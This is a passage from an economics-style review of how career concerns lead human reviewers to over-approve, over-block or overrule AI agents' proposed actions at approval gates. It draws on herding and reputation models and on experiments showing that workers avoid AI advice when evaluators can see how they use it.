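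The prediction of complete silence also holds only when the reviewer's evidence is weak. In a different model with normally distributed signals, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts can always communicate some information, because an expert occasionally sees evidence strong enough to outweigh any initial belief. A reviewer who opens the archive and finds it empty has evidence that strong. The models therefore suggest that reviewers are more likely to suppress hunches than proof.

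If skilled people's errors are correlated, even someone with proof that a decision is wrong may go along with it. In an example from the 2000 comment, some signals reveal the truth for certain, but smart managers are only slightly more likely than dumb ones to receive them. A follower who knows the investment will fail may still copy a well-regarded leader, because being wrong along with the leader is stronger evidence of skill than being right alone. It is hard to believe that a reviewer who has found an empty archive would do the same, if only because they would care about the lost orders, whereas the managers in the example care only about reputation.

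*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested the theory in a laboratory. A reporter saw private information and sent a message to an evaluator, who then learned the truth and assessed how well informed the reporter was. Misreporting was common even when honesty could have been an equilibrium. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the answer was more uncertain. But the working-paper version notes that a large share of reports were truthful even when reporters would have gained by lying. Real reviewers at a gate with a 99% base rate would probably lean towards approval without all becoming useless, although the experiment's participants had no careers at stake.

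If reviewers do adjust their decisions for career reasons, asking them to record their confidence may not help, because they may report high confidence when an evaluator will read the ratings. Confidence ratings are more informative when the evaluator cannot connect them to a reviewer.

### The agent in the leader's place

Herding makes approval more likely with an agent than with the leader in Scharfstein and Stein's model. Followers in the model see the leader's refusals and copy those too. An agent usually makes no request when it decides against an action, so a reviewer who herds on the agent can only approve.

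Whether a reviewer gains by following the agent depends first on what the evaluator thinks of the agent. In the model, agreement protects the follower because the leader might be smart, and a smart leader's mistake shows that the project was hard to judge. Suppose the evaluator is certain that the agent is skilled and that a skilled reviewer would always read the evidence the same way. With the numbers used above, a reviewer who agrees with the agent has a reputation of 0.67 whether the action succeeds or fails. A reviewer who disagrees falls to zero, even when the agent was wrong, because no skilled reviewer would have disagreed.

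An evaluator may instead think of the agent as a tool that the reviewer is responsible for using properly. A mistaken approval then looks like a failure to check the tool, and the reviewer can't share the blame with the agent. Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and AI bear on which view is more common, but the herding models assume that the evaluator sees the leader as a second decision-maker.

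Being wrong along with the agent protects a reviewer less if skilled reviewers rely on different evidence from the agent. If both read an out-of-date table description, both will be misled, and the evaluator can reasonably conclude that anyone would have approved. This is close to the assumption in Scharfstein and Stein's model. But organisations often use human reviewers because they know things the agent doesn't, such as that the legal department has asked to keep the old orders. Skilled reviewers would then catch many of the agent's errors. If they catch 80% and unskilled reviewers catch 20%, as in the earlier example, the evaluator's probability that a newcomer is skilled falls from 0.50 to 0.20 when the newcomer approves a harmful action. In Scharfstein and Stein's case, it would fall only to 0.46.

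Blame can also shift to someone who doesn't review the actions. Suppose half of the harmful actions come from a hidden fault in the vendor's product, which no reviewer could detect, and the evaluator can't tell these from the rest. Skilled reviewers now miss 60% of harmful actions and unskilled reviewers miss 90%, so a wrongful approval lowers the newcomer's reputation to 0.40 rather than 0.20. A company policy that tells reviewers to accept a certain kind of command would have a similar effect, because even skilled reviewers would follow it. But if the organisation created the gate so that a named person would answer for each action, blaming the vendor or the policy's author may do little to protect the reviewer.

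Reviewers who know something about their own ability are less likely to copy others. In a version of the model analysed in the 2000 comment, managers receive private hints about whether they are smart. If half of all managers are smart, even the more promising managers copy the leader unless they are at least 67% sure of their own skill. If smart managers' errors are unrelated and their signals are right 80% of the time, being 55% sure is enough. An experienced administrator could easily meet either threshold, but a new employee might not.

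*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026) has a related result for a contest between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. In equilibrium, the expert can be honest, while the quack imitates the expert and sometimes panders to what the judge already believes. If reviewers behaved the same way, the easy approvals would come mainly from those who understood the actions least.

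A second human approver fits the original model better than the agent does. Two administrators who must both sign off on a deletion both have careers, and the evaluator can compare them directly. If the second can see the first's approval, Ottaviani and Sørensen's example with even odds suggests that the second signature may add no information, even if the second administrator saw something the first missed. For the signatures to be independent, each administrator would have to decide before seeing the other's answer.

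### Complaints from the person who was blocked

Reviewers may also approve too much because blocking an action annoys someone who can show that the block was wrong. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007 discussion paper, published in a journal in 2009) models this problem for officials who regulate electricity companies. The name comes from an older suggestion that regulators try to minimize squawking.

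A regulator must be tough or generous with a company. Toughness is right if the company's costs are low, and generosity if they are high. The company knows its costs exactly, but the regulator sees only an imperfect signal of them. The regulator knows how able they are and wants to make good decisions, but also cares about their reputation with future employers or professional peers. The company can promise in advance to expose any mistaken tough decision and to keep quiet about mistaken generosity.

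Suppose able regulators are right 80% of the time, less able ones are right 60% of the time, and the two types are equally common. If everyone follows their signals, a generous decision leaves a regulator's reputation at 0.50. A tough decision raises it to 0.57 if the company has no mistake to expose, and lowers it to 0.33 if the company proves the decision wrong. An able regulator therefore expects a reputation of 0.52 from a tough decision and welcomes the scrutiny, while a less able one expects only 0.48 and would rather be generous, even when the signal indicates that costs are probably low.

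With these numbers, less able regulators start giving in once they value reputation more than 8.4 times as much as the satisfaction of a right decision. The value of reputation here is what it is worth to them to go from being seen as certainly less able to being seen as certainly able. They don't always give in, because then only able regulators would be tough, and less able ones would want to be tough to look able. In equilibrium, they are sometimes generous when their own signal favors being tough, and this happens more often the more they value reputation.

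When Leaver's model is applied to an approval gate, blocking is the tough decision, and the colleague whose agent needs permission takes the company's place. This colleague often knows more about the action than the reviewer or the manager does, and can return with evidence that the command was safe, which makes the complaint more damaging than one that only expresses irritation. The colleague has little reason to report that the reviewer approved something harmful for them. Only the less able reviewers approve too much in Leaver's model, whereas all of Scharfstein and Stein's followers copy. These less able reviewers are the ones whose judgement most needs a check.

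Leaver tested the idea on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states between 1982 and 1990. State commissioners serve fixed terms whose length varies by state. A commissioner with a longer term spends more of their career in the job and should worry less about their career afterwards. The model therefore predicts that longer terms lead to more reviews of electricity prices when companies' costs are falling, which is when a review is likely to hurt the company. The rival theory, that companies bribe regulators, predicts fewer reviews, because longer terms give corrupt relationships time to develop.

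The data supported Leaver's prediction. Among companies whose costs fell most steeply, a review was about 12 percentage points more likely under a six-year term than under a five-year term, but there was no difference among companies whose costs rose most steeply. An extra year in the term was also associated with household electricity bills about $20 a year lower.

These results are fairly good evidence against the bribery theory, but weaker evidence that regulators were avoiding complaints. Leaver did not observe complaints or reputations, and the records did not consistently show whether the company or the commission had started a review. Commissioners with longer terms might also hold more reviews because they have had time to learn the job. Leaver points out that reviews fell abruptly in states that shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost much experience. But reviews were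 becoming less common overall during the period, and an abrupt fall could have other causes. For office reviewers, the study mainly supports the general idea that job security can make people more willing to make unpopular decisions.

### Which mistake costs the reviewer more

The same model can predict too much blocking. If only mistaken generosity comes to light, Leaver's less able regulators become too tough. If both kinds of mistake come to light, or neither does, the bias disappears. Leaver therefore suggests giving a voice to people with opposing interests and using independent audits that publicise good decisions as well as bad ones.

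A rough calculation combines this point with the efficient rule for approving. Let a be the career harm from a wrongful approval multiplied by the chance that the evaluator discovers it, and let b be the same product for a wrongful block. A reviewer who thought only about avoiding these penalties would approve when the probability that the action is sound is at least

a / (a + b).

The efficient threshold is L / (G + L), so the reviewer approves too readily when a/b is less than L/G and blocks too readily when it is greater.

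Suppose every wrongful approval is discovered and lowers the reviewer's career value by 10 units, while one wrongful block in four is discovered and lowers it by 1 unit. Then a is 10, b is 0.25, and the reviewer needs to be 97.6% sure before approving. That threshold is too lax for the deletion and much too strict for the restart, so the same reviewer with the same evaluator can approve some actions too readily and block others too readily.

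Complaints lower the reviewer's threshold. If colleagues expose every wrongful block, b rises to 1 and the threshold falls to about 91%. It falls further when harm is hard to notice or trace. An outage an hour after approval is easy to trace to the reviewer, but if an approved command gives too many people access to customer records, the leak might come a year later and people might not connect it with the approval. Approval models fit actions with hard-to-trace harm better, especially when an impatient colleague is waiting.

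How often actions are harmful determines how confident a reviewer remains after seeing a warning sign. The table uses the 97.6% career threshold and the same weak warning as before, from a reviewer whose signals are right 65% of the time.

| Requests that are sound | Confidence after the warning | Reviewer's decision | Efficient for the deletion | Efficient for the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
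| 90% | 83% | Block | Block | Approve |
| 99% | 98.2% | Approve | Block | Approve |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The reviewer wrongly blocks restarts when one request in ten is harmful, as the blocking models predict, but wrongly approves deletions when one in a hundred is harmful. At one in a thousand, a weak warning no longer justifies blocking either action, and career concerns do no damage in these cases.

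The penalties would not stay fixed in practice. As harmful actions become rarer, an evaluator has more reason to assume that a block was a mistake, which raises the penalty b and makes approval safer for the reviewer. Too much approval is therefore most likely to matter when harmful actions are rare but very damaging, because the organisation needs to be nearly certain that an action is safe, while the reviewer's career benefits from going along with the agent.

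## Models in which reviewers overrule the AI to look skilled

A reviewer who always agrees with the agent never makes a mistake that the agent didn't also make, but gives the evaluator little reason to keep paying for a reviewer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports an experiment in which online workers feared that relying on AI would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows that this concern can lead rational workers to contradict an AI that they know is more accurate than they are.

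### Why efficient use of the AI breaks down

In Weitzner's model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. Half of all workers are skilled, and each worker knows their own type. A skilled worker's private signal is right with probability s and an unskilled worker's with probability u. An AI's prediction is right with probability α. The AI is more accurate than unskilled workers and less accurate than skilled ones, so u < α < s. The manager sees the AI's prediction, the worker's prediction and eventually the outcome. The worker cares only about reputation.

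Without the AI, every worker reports their signal honestly, because being right is the only way to look skilled. With the AI, predictions would be most accurate if unskilled workers repeated its answer and skilled workers relied on their own signals. Suppose s is 95% and the manager expects workers to behave this way. The manager then believes that only skilled workers override the AI, so overriding it raises a worker's reputation to 1 even if the worker turns out to be wrong. A worker who follows the AI gets a reputation of at most 0.49. Every worker would therefore want to override the AI, including those whose signal agrees with it, and the manager's expectation would be wrong.

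Weitzner found exactly one equilibrium in which being right improves a worker's reputation. In it, skilled workers always report their own signal. Unskilled workers follow the AI whenever it agrees with their signal, and with probability γ when it disagrees.

| | AI turns out to be wrong | AI turns out to be right |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker overrides** | s / [s + (1 − γ)u] | (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (1 − γ)(1 − u)] |
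| **Worker follows** | (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (1 − u) + γu] | s / [s + u + γ(1 − u)] |

An unskilled worker whose signal conflicts with the AI's prediction believes that the AI is wrong with probability

q = (1 − α)u / [(1 − α)u + α(1 − u)].

Write R for the reputation in each cell of the table. In equilibrium, this worker must be indifferent between overriding and following, so

q[R(override, AI wrong) − R(follow, AI wrong)] = (1 − q)[R(follow, AI right) − R(override, AI right)].

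The left side is what the worker expects to gain by contradicting an AI that is wrong, and the right side is what they expect to lose by contradicting one that is right. If unskilled workers overrode less often than this, an override would be a stronger sign of skill, so more of them would override. Weitzner points out that the result is essentially the same if, instead of randomizing, unskilled workers receive signals that vary in precision and override only when a signal is precise enough.

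### How much accuracy the overrides cost

In Weitzner's own example, unskilled workers are right 55% of the time, the AI 60% and skilled workers 62%. Unskilled workers lose little accuracy by overriding the AI because it is only slightly more accurate than they are, so they follow it in only about 1.5% of disagreements. On average, the workers' predictions are right 58.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 61% if both were used efficiently.

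A good agent is more accurate than that. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, unskilled workers 60% and skilled workers 95%. Unskilled workers now follow the AI about 79% of the time when they disagree with it. The resulting reputations are as follows.

| | AI turns out to be wrong | AI turns out to be right |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker overrides** | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| **Worker follows** | 0.05 | 0.51 |

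An unskilled worker who disagrees with this AI knows the AI has a one in seven chance of being wrong. The worker gains 0.83 by contradicting the AI if it is wrong and loses 0.14 if it is right, so a worker who contradicts it neither gains nor loses on average. Combined accuracy is 89.3%, slightly below the AI's 90% and well below the efficient 92.5%.

The skilled workers' overrides are right 68% of the time and the unskilled workers' 14% of the time. Overall, 47% are right, which is less than half, so overrides do more harm than good when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Weitzner notes that most of the bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, though simple mistakes, rather than a wish to look skilled, could also explain that.

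In Scharfstein and Stein's herding model, a lone mistake damages a reputation more than a shared one. Here a mistake shared with the AI does more damage, leaving the worker with a reputation of 0.05, compared with 0.37 after a lone mistake. This is because the AI's errors are unrelated to the workers', so a skilled worker would usually have caught the AI's mistake.

A more accurate AI reduces the number of overrides made to look skilled. Contradicting it is more likely to be a mistake, and skilled workers disagree with it less often, so an override is weaker evidence of skill. But in the same equations, workers can still fall further behind the AI when only its accuracy increases.

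| Accuracy of the AI | Disagreements in which unskilled workers follow it | Combined accuracy | Efficient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 79% | 89.3% | 92.5% |
| 94% | 83% | 91.6% | 94.5% |

At 80%, the workers improve on the AI despite their posturing. At 94%, the organisation would do better without them. Combined accuracy can fall below the AI's only when the average worker is less accurate than the AI. (Weitzner's Proposition 5 prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the proof uses the right one.)

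### Overriding warnings as well as reassurances

Suppose an AI labels each proposed action safe or dangerous before the reviewer decides. A reviewer who overrides the AI to look skilled blocks some actions labelled safe and approves some labelled dangerous, whereas a reflexive blocker blocks actions with either label.

For the deletion of old orders, overruling the AI does harm in one direction and helps in the other. With the numbers above, an unskilled reviewer who contradicts the AI is right one time in seven. Approving a deletion that the AI has labelled dangerous therefore loses about 85 hours on average compared with blocking it. A reviewer who blocks one labelled safe in order to look skilled accidentally saves about 13 hours on average, because a one in seven chance of harm is far too high for an action that requires 99% confidence.

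Weitzner assumes even odds, but the argument can also work when harm is rare. Suppose 99% of deletions are sound, the accuracies are unchanged, and a deletion is worth blocking when its chance of harm exceeds 1%. If the AI labels a deletion safe but the reviewer's own evidence suggests danger, the chance of harm is 2.1% for a skilled reviewer and 0.2% for an unskilled one, so only the skilled reviewer should block it. If the AI labels it dangerous but the reviewer's evidence is reassuring, the chances are 0.5% and 5.7%, so only the skilled reviewer should approve it. Under this efficient rule, only skilled reviewers override the AI in either direction, which gives unskilled reviewers the same reason to imitate them.

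A bigger difference is that an action blocked at the gate has no result. Weitzner notes that the model fits investment decisions best when the firm can tell how a rejected investment would have turned out. In *Careerist Judges*, Levy similarly notes that theories of career concerns assume the truth eventually comes out, but that nobody may ever learn whether a judge decided correctly.

Suppose the actions in the example are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the results of blocked actions are hidden. When their own evidence disagrees with the AI, unskilled reviewers then override 39% of its "safe" labels and 18% of its "dangerous" ones, compared with 21% of each when all results are visible. A mistaken block leaves no evidence against the reviewer, so blocking an action the AI labeled safe is a less risky way to look independent than approving one it labeled dangerous.

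Weitzner restricts the model to important, fairly infrequent decisions, because a manager who sees many results soon learns who is skilled. An engineer who answers 50 prompts a day shouldn't need to overrule the AI to look skilled if the evaluator checks how those decisions turned out. But if the evaluator looks only at incidents and a few memorable interventions, a long log of approvals may do little to show the engineer's skill.

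### When the agent proposes an action without judging its safety

Agents often ask for permission because a developer's rule requires it, and the request may contain no assessment of risk. The meaning of a block then depends on how the evaluator interprets the request. When Azure SRE Agent diagnoses a slow app and proposes a restart, an engineer who denies the request appears to reject the diagnosis. If the evaluator sees such proposals as recommendations, blocking is the only way to override them, so a reviewer who overrides the agent to look skilled behaves exactly like one who blocks by reflex. An organisation could tell the two apart by labelling actions as safe or dangerous and checking whether the same reviewers also approve actions labelled dangerous.

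If the evaluator sees the AI's request as a formality, a reviewer who blocks it isn't contradicting an opinion. A block can still suggest skill if skilled reviewers block more often than unskilled ones, but the reviewer gains nothing from disagreement itself. Chen's model, in which people who know their own ability take too many risks, may then be the better guide, though the analogy is loose. It would predict that reviewers approve too many actions.

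Reviewers who can edit a proposal can show independence without rejecting it. Weitzner suggests that if workers gave a number instead of choosing between two answers, the distance between their number and the AI's would signal skill. A reviewer might similarly rewrite a command that needed no changes so that the log shows a contribution. Most of these edits would be harmless, but each one creates a command that the agent hasn't tested.

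### People who know their own ability

In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy (2004) found that decision-makers who care about their reputation contradict public information too often, because contradiction can look like competence. That information may be an adviser's recommendation or what everyone already expected. In an earlier working paper, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*, Levy (2000) obtained this result without assuming that the decision-maker and the adviser compete for wages or a future job. So a reviewer can have a reason to contradict the agent even if they don't fear that it will replace them.

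Levy also found that some decision-makers refuse to consult advisers even when advice is free. A reviewer might likewise choose not to read the AI's risk assessment. In Levy's model, advisers who care only about the outcome distort their recommendations because they expect to be contradicted. An AI's developer could do the same. If reviewers keep blocking actions labelled safe, the developer might make the labels sound more certain, which would make them less useful to an honest reviewer.

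Overruling the AI to look skilled is nearly the opposite of what Ottaviani and Sørensen predict, which is that experts lean towards the expected answer. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, explain how both can be right. Managers herd when they have no private information about their own ability, and inefficiently go against the herd ("anti-herd") when they have enough. A reviewer who doesn't know whether they are skilled may take disagreeing with a trusted agent as a sign that they aren't, and hide the disagreement. A reviewer who knows they are unskilled, and that skilled colleagues disagree with the agent confidently, can imitate those colleagues by overruling it.

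If people learn their ability through experience, new reviewers should go along with the agent too often and experienced ones should contradict it too often. But experienced reviewers may also have reputations that are hard to change, which would reduce their incentive to contradict the agent. Competition can also matter. In Horner and Onuchic's contest, the quack sometimes panders to the judge's existing beliefs, but in a version with only one speaker, the quack may contradict them.

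### Defending earlier decisions

Reviewers also have to decide whether to stand by their past judgements. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) studied a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager exaggerates their own information at first and later becomes too reluctant to act on new information. "Young" and "old" refer more to time spent on the decision than to age.

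Suppose everyone expects a project to deserve an investment of 100, and a manager's first private signal suggests 200. A skilled manager, whose signals are precise, might reasonably invest 180, while an unskilled one should move only to 140. A large change therefore suggests skill, so managers move further than their information justifies. They lose nothing by departing from the original 100 because it was never their own estimate. Later, however, a large change suggests that the manager's earlier decisions were wrong, because a manager whose early signals were good should have little to correct.

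The same thing could happen in how a reviewer treats one kind of command. In the first week, the reviewer might block it on weak evidence to look attentive. After approving it 50 times, they might keep approving it despite a new warning, because a block would raise questions about the earlier approvals. A reviewer who has turned off prompts for that kind of command has an even more visible decision to defend. Both mistakes come from the wish to look skilled, so an evaluator who checks only new reviewers, or only veterans, could misjudge whether career concerns make reviewers block too much or approve too much.

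*Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (Wei Li, 2005) models an expert who knows their own ability and gives an early report, then a final one based on better information. If skilled experts' information improves faster, a changed answer can be a sign of skill. Mediocre experts still tend to repeat their first answer because being right both times earns the highest pay, even though being wrong both times earns the lowest.

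Suppose a reviewer gives a first answer, runs a database query, and then reverses the answer. The reversal should look better if competent people learn a lot from such queries, and worse if competent people would have seen the problem at once. It also matters when the answers are recorded. If the principal asks for both reports at the end, Li's expert gives the final answer twice, and the early opinion is lost.

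### Whether the AI shows its reasons

When an AI explains its advice, an evaluator can infer what a reviewer concedes by accepting it. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two kinds of disagreement. In an attention difference, the AI detects something the person overlooked, such as an empty archive that a reviewer never opened. In a comprehension difference, both have the same facts but interpret them differently. For example, both might see that the archive contains one order, but the reviewer takes it for a harmless test file while the AI classifies it as a failed backup. A reviewer who accepts the AI's warning admits only to an oversight in the first case, but to weaker judgement in the second.

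In the career-concerns version of the model, skilled people always know which piece of evidence matters, while unskilled people identify it less reliably than the AI does. People know whether they are skilled, and the evaluator sees both their initial and final decisions. The main results concern cases where the person first finds nothing wrong and the AI then reports a problem.

When the AI shows its reasons, skilled people accept a correction about something they missed, so unskilled people can accept one too without looking unskilled. When the disagreement comes from a difference in comprehension, skilled people rightly keep their own decision. Unskilled people would be more accurate if they deferred to the AI, but they also keep their own decision because deferring would reveal that they are unskilled.

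Hiding the reasons can remove this stigma. Suppose a person would be 90% confident in the AI's warning if it came from evidence they had missed, and 30% confident if it came from a different interpretation. If they can't tell which it is and think both equally likely, their confidence is 60%, and they accept the warning. The model assumes that even skilled people accept the warning when its reasons are hidden. Accepting it then no longer suggests a lack of skill, so unskilled people can benefit from the AI. Skilled people lose some accuracy, because they now defer in cases where they would have been right to disagree. Decisions improve on average only if skilled people are rare enough.

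Li and colleagues connect this result with a study by DeStefano and colleagues, in which people followed an unexplained inventory algorithm more often than a similarly accurate one they could interpret, and performed better with it. That finding fits the theory but doesn't show that reputation caused the difference.

Several conditions limit the case for hiding the AI's reasons at an approval gate. In the model, the AI can overlook real problems but doesn't raise false alarms. If false alarms were its typical error, hiding its reasons would make people less willing to accept its warnings. The benefit may also disappear if later audits let skilled people prove they were right to resist. It also applies only to missed dangers, not to cases where a reviewer distrusts an action the AI labels safe. In the career-concerns version, neither skilled nor unskilled people drop such objections because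 of the AI.

Hiding the AI's reasons has another advantage in the model, because reviewers who can't inspect its evidence gain more from collecting their own. But it also creates a danger when the reviewer and the AI agree. The AI might find that an archive is empty, give this little weight and label the deletion safe. A reviewer who hadn't opened the archive would then approve the deletion, even though knowing the archive was empty would have changed their mind.

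## Experiments on workers whose use of AI advice is visible

In Weitzner's model, workers overrule an accurate AI because deferring to it would make them look unskilled. *Barriers to AI Adoption* reports the results of an experiment that tested whether real workers do this. David Almog of Northwestern University ran it in July 2025 on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. He let an evaluator see how often some workers deferred to the AI, hid this information for others, and compared the two groups.

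### A job sorting blurred images

Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States who had done similar work. One later withdrew. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After the worker chose a category, the software showed an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it sometimes misclassified images that look easy to people.

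The job paid $10, and Almog promised to invite 30% of the workers to repeat it for $20. An HR specialist scored each worker's anonymised record to guide the invitations. The chance of an invitation ranged from 22% for the lowest-scoring tenth of workers to 40% for the highest-scoring tenth, though workers didn't know the formula.

In the private group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker's final answers were. In two public groups, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to judge who would be most accurate if they did the same AI-assisted task again. A worker who trusted those instructions had no reason to turn down good advice.

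Workers in the public groups followed the AI's advice less often than those in the private group. They changed their answers on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% in the private group, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate.

The public groups' extra refusals were about as well chosen as random ones. In the private group, the AI's advice raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points. Almog calculated that if these workers had refused a random 14% of the recommendations they accepted, the gain would have shrunk to 20.4 points. The actual gain in the public groups was 20.3 points. About a quarter of the private group beat the AI's 85% accuracy by combining its advice with their own judgement, compared with 18.5% of the public groups.

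To reassure them, workers in one of the public groups were told that the specialist knew every candidate had passed a screening and had a solid record on Upwork. Almog expected this to reduce the effect of visibility, but it made no detectable difference. Switching fell by 4.6 points with the reassurance and 4.0 without it, and accuracy fell by 2.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. Workers often said afterwards that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

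This result is a weak test of Holmstrom's argument that career pressure fades as a person's record grows, though it appears to conflict with it. The specialist heard the same praise for every candidate, so no worker gained an advantage over the others competing for the repeat job. A manager who has watched one engineer handle 200 incidents knows much more than the specialist did. Almog also found similar effects among workers with long and short Upwork histories, but the specialist couldn't see those histories.

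### Fear of seeming unsure

Almog used the public reviews that Upwork employers leave on workers' profiles to find out what workers thought their AI use would reveal. After the task, each worker chose whether their review would describe them as hard-working, highly skilled at such tasks, or confident in their own judgement. Workers in the public groups also learned that the review would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. The choice seemed to have real consequences, since future employers would read the review.

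| Statement chosen | Private group | Public groups |
|---|---|---|
| Strong effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| High skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Effort was the most popular choice in both columns, so the evidence that workers feared seeming unsure of themselves is the shift towards confidence. In a later questionnaire, workers ranked confidence as the least important of the three traits to signal in general, but the most important in work that involves AI.

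The instructions weaken this measure because they reminded workers in the public groups that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, and that their statement could help address this. The choice therefore shows which trait workers thought was in doubt after someone had suggested a problem, although the instructions did not tell them to choose confidence. When Almog asked these workers whether the review should mention their AI use, about 30% objected, which is some sign that the worry was sincere. Almog left it out of everyone's review.

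This fear could be stronger for someone who approves an agent's actions, because exercising judgement is most of the job. A reviewer who defers to the agent has less work of their own to cite than an annotator, who can still claim to have worked hard on the first answer before deferring to an AI.

### Workers in the evaluator's role

Workers who expect a penalty for using AI might be wrong about how evaluators will judge them. Almog therefore asked 93 returning workers from the public groups to evaluate others by scoring 20 real profiles, each showing a worker's accuracy and AI use in the first job. Each evaluator would be paired with one of these workers, more likely one they had ranked highly, and would earn 25 cents for each answer their partner got right. This gave evaluators a financial reason to care only about future accuracy.

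Evaluators still penalised AI use. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points. Adopting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Almog found a clear effect of AI use in the scores of 70 individual evaluators, 69 of whom gave lower scores for more AI use.

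Because the AI was more accurate than every worker in this task, heavier AI users seem unlikely to do worse next time than equally accurate workers who used it less, so the penalty would be hard to justify on that basis. But the evaluators may have inferred that AI use mattered because they had just done a job in which a specialist would see their own. An organisation that puts each reviewer's override rate on a manager's dashboard could similarly give the impression that the rate matters.

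Almog's formal model makes it possible to compare this penalty with what workers did. Suppose the AI is right with probability κ and the worker thinks their own first answer is right with probability p. If nobody sees the switches, the worker should switch whenever p is at most κ. If the evaluator treats each switch as being as bad as λ wrong answers, the worker should switch only when

p ≤ κ − λ.

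With κ = 0.85 and the returning workers' penalty of λ = 0.36, the cutoff is 0.49. A worker who followed this rule would refuse good advice only when their own answer had about an even chance or better of being right, so they would lose at most 0.36 correct answers per extra refusal. In the experiment, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and switching fell by 4.3, a loss of about 0.63 correct answers per extra refusal. Under the returning workers' own scoring, the public groups lost 2.7 points for accuracy and gained only about 1.5 for using less AI.

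These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the posturing didn't serve even the workers' own goals. The workers may have expected the specialist to be harsher than they were themselves, or trusted their first answers too much.

### The same task with no job to win

People may also hide their use of AI out of embarrassment, whether or not it affects their pay. Almog (2025) tested this in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* with 220 people recruited through Prolific. They did the same kind of task for $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won the bonus. For half of them, the caller would also review how often they had used the AI and compare it with the average. The caller had no further work to offer and knew participants only by an ID number, though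 their cameras were on.

| | Upwork, AI use private | Upwork, AI use visible | Prolific, AI use not discussed | Prolific, AI use discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

The effect was about as large when no career was at stake. Of the 110 people whose coming call would cover their AI use, 42 felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 whose call wouldn't. Almog also found that the effect was concentrated among participants from ethnic minorities, with no effect among white participants. The Upwork experiment had twice as many people and showed no such difference, so the difference here may be due to chance.

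The Prolific result shows that embarrassment alone can make people refuse good advice, so career concerns may not explain all, or even most, of the Upwork result. Subtracting one effect from the other would be misleading, because a live conversation is probably more embarrassing than appearing as an anonymous line in a specialist's spreadsheet. To isolate career concerns, an experimenter would have to keep the same observer and change only whether that person could rehire the worker.

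The same problem affects the test that shows a reviewer's decisions to some evaluators and hides them from others. A change in the reviewer's behaviour could come from career concerns or from embarrassment, which have different remedies. If a company promised never to use approval logs in promotions, reviewers who worried about promotion might relax, but some would still not want a colleague to see that they approve everything.

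### How observers rate people who use AI

Other experiments suggest that workers are often right to expect a penalty. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll report four experiments with more than 4,400 people, which Dolan (2025) summarises in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one experiment, 1,215 participants read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a human colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, so the penalty was for using AI rather than for getting help in general.

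An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), attributes this to the difficulty of assigning credit. When AI reduces the effort and ability that a task requires, even a fair-minded evaluator would learn less about a worker from a success with AI than from one without it.

People's own familiarity with AI also affects how they judge workers who use it. In another experiment, 1,718 participants acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had done in a visual task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose daily users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty for using AI disappeared for digital tasks that clearly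 suited AI, and AI users even seemed a slightly better fit for them.

Managers at companies that run AI agents are probably familiar with AI, so these findings suggest they would impose a smaller penalty. But familiarity doesn't always remove it. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to rate the person who wrote a piece of code. All the engineers saw the same code, but they rated the writer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the writer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

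How a person uses AI can also affect how peers rate their skill. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* reports an experiment in which 276 clinicians rated a fictional physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for a physician who used no AI, 4.99 for one who used it to check a decision, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for deciding. The same clinicians thought AI could make decisions more accurate.

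Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) gave 491 people in Britain 40 pence each to keep or spend on destroying a stranger's £1 bonus. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus. The strangers had earned their bonuses by counting emojis in pictures, some with an AI's help. Participants destroyed 36% of the bonus on average when the stranger had used the AI for every picture, and less when the stranger had used it less.

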